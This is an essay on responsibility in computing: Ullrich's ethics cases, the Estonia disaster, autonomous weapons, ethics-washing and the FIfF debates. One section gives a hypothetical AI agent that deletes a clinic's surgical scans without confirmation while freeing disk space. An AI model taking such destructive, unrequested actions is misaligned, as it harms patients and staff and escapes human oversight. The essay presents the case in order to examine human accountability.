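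These emergencies involve strangers and last a few minutes, whereas a software team may work together for years. In a staged robbery, the effect disappeared when participants believed the victim knew them personally. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be weaker among colleagues than the seizure experiment suggests. But it could well be strong when those affected are people beside a lake in Inner Mongolia whom no one on the team will ever meet.

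The experiments show that people in a crowd feel less responsible, but the sceptic claims that they actually are. Bierhoff and Rohmann raise this difference as a question and leave it open. Maring's chapter on the ferry *Estonia* is a better test, because each contribution there does look too small. The ship sank in the Baltic on 28 September 1994, killing 852 people, after its bow visor tore off and let water onto the car deck, an open space without bulkheads. Thirty centimetres of water on such a deck weigh about a thousand tonnes and can capsize a ship within minutes.

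The official commission blamed weak hinges on the bow visor, and the German shipyard blamed poor maintenance and sailing too fast for the weather. According to witnesses, the crew sent its distress call half an hour after water started coming in. The Swedish shipping authority had not reacted to earlier reports of trouble with the visors on such ferries. The shipping companies paid the Estonian inspectors who were supposed to check their ships. Bulkheads on the car deck would have helped, but they make loading slower, and competing ferry lines are short of time. Swedish prosecutors closed their investigation because they could not prove a crime.

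Maring concludes that many people were responsible and that the search for a single culprit only produces scapegoats. He proposes distributing responsibility by a principle of subsidiarity. Individuals should bear as much of it as possible, and only what they cannot do, or cannot fairly be expected to do, passes to the organisation and then to the state. For example, a software developer can test her own component and ask what it is for, but she usually cannot delay the release by a month, so the deadline is the firm's responsibility. If no firm can take the extra month unless its competitors do too, the legislature has to require it of all of them.

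This is the best reply to the sceptic. It is Maring's, not Ullrich's, but something close to it follows from the double responsibility. The editors ask each person to think about consequences, and that duty doesn't shrink when colleagues have it too. The library experiment suggests that asking a particular person to look after a particular thing makes them feel this duty. The article on organisational structures in the GI guidelines takes a similar approach. In *Responsibility and the Work of IT-Professionals*, Bittner and Hornecker also look for responsibility more in routine work than in the "big" ethical issues. They find many opportunities there to do the right thing, and many circumstances that get in the way.

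With this reply, we can say what each of five hundred people should have done, but the relatives of the dead may still find no one whom a court will convict. People at each level can also misuse Maring's principle by claiming that the job belonged to the level above. He sees this risk, since he asks his readers whether people can use collective responsibility to get rid of their own.

### When nobody reads the output

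AI agents create a different difficulty. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, in a loop that can run for hours. A clinic might tell an agent to free space on a full server. The agent lists the files and deletes the largest of the old ones, including scans that a surgeon needs on Monday. The casebook's editors wrote that a program runs and someone then interprets the result, but in this example nobody interpreted the list of files before the agent acted on it.

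In the first issue of its journal for 2020, the FIfF argued that there can be no ethics of machines, because a machine always acts as its human programmer dictates, however complex the program. This argument is inadequate for an agent, since no programmer told it to delete those scans and none could have predicted that choice by examining the model. Ullrich's 2016 talk also counts against the argument, because he complained that people were handing over problems they had not understood. In the same passage, the FIfF asks a better question, which is who can be held responsible for an autonomous system. With a conventional weapon, both the person who gave the order and the person who pressed the button can be held responsible.

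A stronger reply is that the decision was made earlier. Someone at the clinic chose to let the model's output count as a command, gave the agent permission to delete and did not require a person to confirm. That person interpreted all the results in advance by treating them as good enough to act on. The officer at the station does much the same if he decides in the morning to stop everyone the system reports. Ullrich does not make this argument in the talk, and the editors' sentence about interpretation assumes that a person interprets the output after the program runs. But the argument follows from their premises. If calculating never amounts to deciding, then whoever connects a calculation directly to an action has made the decision.

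This person has to answer for taking a risk, since she did not choose to delete the scans. How serious her fault is depends on what she could have known about the agent and how easily she could have limited the risk, for instance with a backup or a rule that the agent may only move files. Ullrich's demand for hatches that technicians can open means here that the clinic needs a record of what the agent did and a way to stop it. The clinic also needs to have asked one particular person to watch the agent, because the company that trained the model, the firm that built the agent and the clinic's own administrator each had a part in the deletion, and each can easily assume that one of the others was watching.

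## Teaching responsibility through cases, 2019 to 2026

The clinic's administrator can ask who is watching the agent only if she realises that somebody should be. The ethics group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) thinks people learn to notice such questions by practising on invented cases. Since 2009 it has published these in a column called *Gewissensbits* ("bits of conscience"), a pun on *Gewissensbisse*, the German word for pangs of conscience. Class, Ullrich and Trinitis (2022) describe the cases there as hypothetical but realistic. The case in Class and Ullrich (2019) is three pages long, which is about the usual length. According to the GI's list of columns, which runs to 2025, Ullrich was contributing by December 2010, when he wrote about sensitive health data with Constanze Kurz, a spokesperson for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. The 2023 casebook contains fifty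 cases.

"Faites vos jeux", which Ullrich wrote with Benjamin Kees in 2017, shows what these cases are like. A small games website has recorded its players' reaction times for years. The founder once wanted to build a gambling machine that adapts to each player, but dropped the idea. Kathleen, the only one who understood the recording system, never had time to remove it. Now the firm is short of money, and a data broker makes a surprisingly high offer for it. Hank, the database administrator, wonders why. He sorts the players into types and shows each type a different fake count of the items left in the shop. This works so well that it frightens him. He disobeys instructions and spends a night replacing the customer numbers in the database with pseudonyms, but keeps the key on a private USB stick. Kees and Ullrich ask whether he was allowed to do this, and what responsibility Kathleen had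 for a data collection that nobody used.

### Why the editors give no solutions

Each case ends with questions but no answers, and Class and colleagues defend this on principle. The solution to an equation with an unknown *x* exists before anyone looks for it, and a student who follows the rules will find it. In ethics, they write, people produce insight only by talking to each other, so there is no algorithm or shortcut for it. Printing "correct" answers would contradict the book's understanding of ethics.

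This combines two claims, that no procedure delivers the right answer and that there is no right answer until people have discussed the matter. The second doesn't follow from the first. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell for every mathematical statement whether it is provable, but few mathematicians conclude that discussion makes a theorem true. The editors also have a better, practical reason for leaving out model answers. In their classes they kept noticing that each participant thought the case had a simple solution, then found that others had a quite different one in mind. With a model answer at the back of the book, students would probably look it up instead of listening to each other.

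The editors start all their deliberations from the principle that human dignity is inviolable, with which the German constitution also opens. They write that some conduct is plainly immoral and that not every answer a group comes up with is a good one. Discussion alone therefore doesn't make an answer right, and even a unanimous group can be wrong. People need practice even with principles that everyone accepts, because the law, the culture and the values in conflict differ from case to case.

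### The weapon that fires by itself

Kurz and Debora Weber-Wulff wrote the case "Assistenzsystem als Killbot?" ("Assistance system as killbot?") in 2018. Ullrich co-edited the book that now includes it.

Ansgar has just finished his master's degree in informatics and taken a full-time job at an arms company. He doesn't particularly like the military, but he knows the firm from his thesis, finds the work interesting and wants to pay off his student debts. The company builds tracked vehicles with fixed defensive weapons and programs them to repel enemy vehicles and spare civilians and animals. It also sells versions of the software to civilian customers, who now bring in much more money than the armed forces.

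Ansgar developed the software over many months with two older colleagues, Ingo and Sabine (not the Sabine of the Inform! case). It analyses data from optical sensors, recognises predefined kinds of object, and separates them from anything it cannot classify with very high probability. A soldier sees the result in real time and decides whether to fire. In the dark, the system is far better than the human eye.

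Management then sends a new written specification that requires the team to connect the recognition software directly to the firing mechanism. If the software identifies a target with very high probability and calculates that it is neither a civilian nor an animal, the weapon will fire without a human pulling the trigger.

Sabine refuses at once and applies for a transfer to the civilian division. She thinks giving a soldier better information is very different from letting the weapon fire by itself. Ingo thinks an honest look at past missions might show that the software makes fewer mistakes than people and therefore protects more civilians. He is willing to go on, but he thinks it will take a lot of research and discussion to decide when an automatic shot is acceptable. Ansgar finds them both rather old-fashioned. He is looking forward to self-driving cars, and he can't believe that anyone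 would seriously trust a soldier's eyes at night over the sensors.

All three could have objected earlier, when they took the job or when soldiers began to rely on their results. Ingo can still refuse to deliver anything until he has seen the tests. Ansgar's last chance comes if both colleagues withdraw, because the company will then need him. Kurz and Weber-Wulff ask whether he may decide alone about software that three people wrote, and how his debts and junior position affect the decision. They ask how anyone could test whether the recognition works in real missions, and whether it makes sense to speak of saving lives with a weapon. They also ask whether it would matter if the team had first developed the software for disaster relief.

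Another question is whether AI software may decide over life and death if it recognises objects much better than people do. In their introduction, the editors reject the idea that software decides at all, since a computer only calculates. By their reasoning, the people who decide are the managers who wrote the specification, the programmers who define "very high probability", and the officer who sends the vehicle out. Sabine comes closest to this view, because she treats connecting the software to the trigger as the act that matters.

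Ingo's argument still needs an answer, because her refusal could lead to more deaths if the software really did kill fewer civilians. But his figures would be weak evidence for letting the software act alone, since they would come from missions in which a soldier could overrule it. An enemy who knew that nobody was checking the software would also have more reason to try to fool it, as the researchers fooled face recognition with spectacle frames.

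Under the Federal Labour Court's ruling, Sabine would be better off than the two doctors who refused to work on the nausea drug, because her employer has other work for her. It is less clear how much her transfer achieves, because the civilian division sells variants of the same software and the weapon will still contain code she wrote.

### What happens in a session

For schools, Class and colleagues recommend at least ninety minutes. The teacher spends no more than fifteen minutes introducing ethical conduct in computing. Students in groups of three to five then receive a case on paper and read it individually for fifteen to twenty minutes. The groups spend about half an hour discussing it and making a poster that outlines a possible solution. Finally, each group takes about five minutes to tell the class what the characters could or should do. In a variation for universities, each group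 argues only from the standpoint of one character, so some students would have to defend Ansgar.

The Technical University of Munich offers a whole seminar of this kind. It begins with a ninety-minute crash course in ethical theory. Each student then gives a talk of about 45 minutes, ends it with two or three theses for a discussion of the same length, and writes a paper of ten to fifteen pages. As many as 350 people have applied for the twelve places, which the editors take as a sign of great interest in the subject. The number is evidence of demand, but not of how the twelve behave when a manager sends them a specification like Ansgar's.

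In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the American counterpart of the GI guidelines, changes how people respond to ethical cases. They gave eleven short cases to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. The researchers measured no difference between these participants' answers and the others'. The experiment did not test the casebook's method of ninety minutes of argument with colleagues, but it suggests that handing out guidelines is not enough.

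### Ethics for show

Even if discussing a case changes what people think, their firm can carry on as before. In their introduction, the editors imagine Ceyda, who leads a development team. Her product has unfinished functions and its test phase was cut short, but the company's prestige depends on the release, and she has to decide whether to go ahead. The editors suggest that firms discuss cases in their regular staff meetings. Ceyda's employer could do so, put photographs of the posters on its website and still release the product unfinished.

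Thiel, in *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much ado about little"), found that written commitments often have this weakness. In 2019, on behalf of the organisation AlgorithmWatch, she collected 109 ethical guidelines on software from 95 companies, associations, governments and other bodies. She judged that 32 were binding enough in form to need some means of enforcement. Only three clearly had one, and another four mentioned supervision without making its powers clear. Thiel could count only procedures that had been made public, so some organisations may have had internal ones. But she also gives the example of Apple, which belonged to a partnership whose members promise to protect privacy. Apple staff nevertheless listened to people's requests to the voice assistant Siri, and by her account the company stopped this only when threatened with a class action. She attributes this to profit still ranking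 far above ethics.

The casebook includes a case on this problem, "Ethisches Reinwaschen" ("Ethical whitewashing"), by Otto Obert and Carsten Trinitis. In it, a European research team leads a pandemic project with several invented countries. The partners are developing an app that traces infections and a system that helps doctors decide whom to treat first when intensive care beds run out. They have agreed on common ethical principles and on five levels of urgency for patients.

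The delegate from Eurasia supports everything because her country wants to look like a model partner. It already watches its people with cameras and a social scoring system and will never use the new products. The United Islands want a secret sixth level that would let them override the other five at will. Asika says openly that it will use its secret service's tracking system instead unless the app reports exactly where infected people's contacts are. The European drug companies would like to weaken the principles but comply to protect their reputation. They also offer an existing medicine free of charge in any pandemic if they get exclusive rights.

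Obert and Trinitis ask their readers to distinguish real conviction, compliance without conviction, complete whitewashing and open disregard. Eurasia is the most agreeable partner and probably the clearest example of whitewashing, because its agreement changes nothing. The drug companies' motives are poor, but patients benefit if the companies follow the rules. Ceyda's firm can be tested in the same way, by checking whether anything about the product changed after the discussion.

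The best reply to the objection is that Ceyda has to recognise a premature release as an ethical question before she can resist it, and that the groups in a session have to propose what someone should do, not just exchange opinions. This is a good defence of the method as training, but the training doesn't help if management can ignore the proposal, and the editors suggest no rule that would oblige a firm to answer it. Thiel wants such obligations. She can imagine approval procedures like those for medical products for software that can strongly affect people's lives, and she would allow no test versions of a program that helps decide who goes to prison.

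### Teaching the people affected

No customers, patients or defendants attend Ceyda's staff meeting, and Ullrich has put much of his own effort into teaching people outside the profession. Alexander von Gernler argued, in the same issue of the FIfF's journal as Thiel's article, that computer scientists have a duty to explain to everyone else the technologies changing their lives. He compared his colleagues to bankers before the financial crisis, well-paid specialists whose products nobody outside their field understood.

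Ullrich bases the duty on the difference between calculating and interpreting. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's description of his project "Artificial Intelligence for Good and for All" (2022 to 2023), someone has to put the number that a complex system produces into context and interpret it. This takes a basic understanding of how the system works, which everyone affected by such systems should have. If the traveller whom the camera mistakes for a wanted man knew that somebody had chosen the threshold for a match, he could ask the officer how high his score was and who had checked it, though the officer would still have to be willing to listen. He wouldn't need to know how a neural network learns.

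Ullrich helped devise the Turing Bus, a mobile education project that ran from 2018 to 2020 with funding from the federal research ministry. It taught school students central concepts of computer science and enabled them to express their political opinions. The environment ministry's AI workshop in Berlin is for a wider public. According to the Prototype Fund, a German programme for open-source software, Ullrich was responsible there for science communication and teaching about AI systems. A 2022 project was meant to develop a workshop method in which people learn by making things themselves and come to see AI as a tool for understanding complex data, such as environmental measurements.

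Klug (2025), in *KI für den Naturschutz*, lists themed evenings and pilot projects for conservationists among the workshop's activities. At the arts festival 48 Stunden Neukölln, the *Eco AI Lab* (2025) offered visitors a program that classifies bird calls and can run on their own small computer, and a comic in which a sea cucumber asks where sustainability belongs in AI development. Ullrich's job at the workshop was on hold from 2023, so these exhibits may owe little to him. The bird program still suits his purpose well, because visitors can hear the bird, compare their judgement with the program's and see that the program is sometimes wrong. Someone refused a loan by a bank's program can't check the result this way.

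His other recent work follows the same line. re:publica's *Stefan Ullrich* announces a game called "Discourse, Data, and Dragons" for its 2024 conference on digital society in Berlin. Six to twelve players use their own ideas to fight species extinction, marine pollution and climate change, constantly discussing and renegotiating what to do under time pressure. In 2026 he spoke in Berlin about convenience, dependency and digital autonomy. Ecologic Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the talk, mentions the energy, water and raw materials that AI consumes and the new dependencies it creates. He had raised the same themes ten years earlier with Kodak's button and the lake near Baotou. The environment has become more prominent in his work, but his basic view appears to be the same.

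### The FIfF debate of 2025 and 2026

Other writers in the FIfF's journal focus more on what computer scientists should refuse to build. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025), Kreowski returns to the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had paid for Weizenbaum's pilot's assistant. Observers considered the initiative a failure before its ten years were up, because the computers of the time were too weak. Kreowski writes that systems that work well now exist for all three of its goals: speech processing, battle management and autonomous vehicles. Companies such as Palantir and Anduril are driving the development, and armed forces hope that language models will shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it. He thinks this hope of superiority makes war more likely. He also suspects that warnings about AI wiping out humanity, signed by the heads of large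 AI companies, distract from the real problems. The warnings could still be correct, even if they are convenient for the companies.

The same issue contains two public declarations. In the Potsdam Call, 34 professors from 21 countries ask political leaders to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands, which turns Sabine's position into a demand on states. In the other, academics refuse on grounds of conscience to work with Israeli institutions they believe are involved in breaches of international law, but they do not call for cutting ties with individual Israeli scholars. The journal's editor, Stefan Hügel, calls this declaration significant but would have liked its principles to be more nuanced.

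The FIfF's conference in Vienna in November 2025 was about which activities and results of informatics are still justifiable during several connected crises. In the proceedings, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), Klaus Nigsch criticises two leading American codes of ethics because they describe in detail how a professional should work honestly, fairly and carefully, but hardly help anyone judge whether the purpose of the work is good. A programmer could follow most of either code while building Ansgar's weapon. Nigsch wants to add the principles of the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, including democratic control of technology. Daniel Guagnin argues in the same issue that developers build their values into a product at every step, so the public should help negotiate its purpose, for example in citizens'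 panels.

A third contributor, Sophia Robyn Merchant, tried AI programming tools and got a program that more or less worked, but she had "very little idea of what was actually happening" in it. Her experience extends Ullrich's argument about education to programmers. If AI writes the code, they too have to interpret output they did not produce, and they need the understanding he wants for everyone else.

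Fuchs-Kittowski (2025), in *Against the Mind of a Mindless Age, the Power of Computers*, goes further than most of these authors. He reports that Weizenbaum often predicted that the next world war would draw on an ideology that reduces people to computers. He calls on computer scientists to help outlaw automated killing and denies that any war can be just. Weizenbaum, who was not a pacifist, had not gone that far.

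Ullrich shares much of this criticism. He belongs to the FIfF and helped reprint Weizenbaum's call to refuse. But he places more emphasis on teaching people to understand and discuss technology, and in his work for the ministry he assumes that some AI is worth building. The signatories in Potsdam want states to forbid what Ansgar's employer is planning, whereas the casebook's approach is for Ansgar to debate the plan with Sabine and Ingo. The debate might well change his mind, but it would need to happen soon because management has already written the specification.
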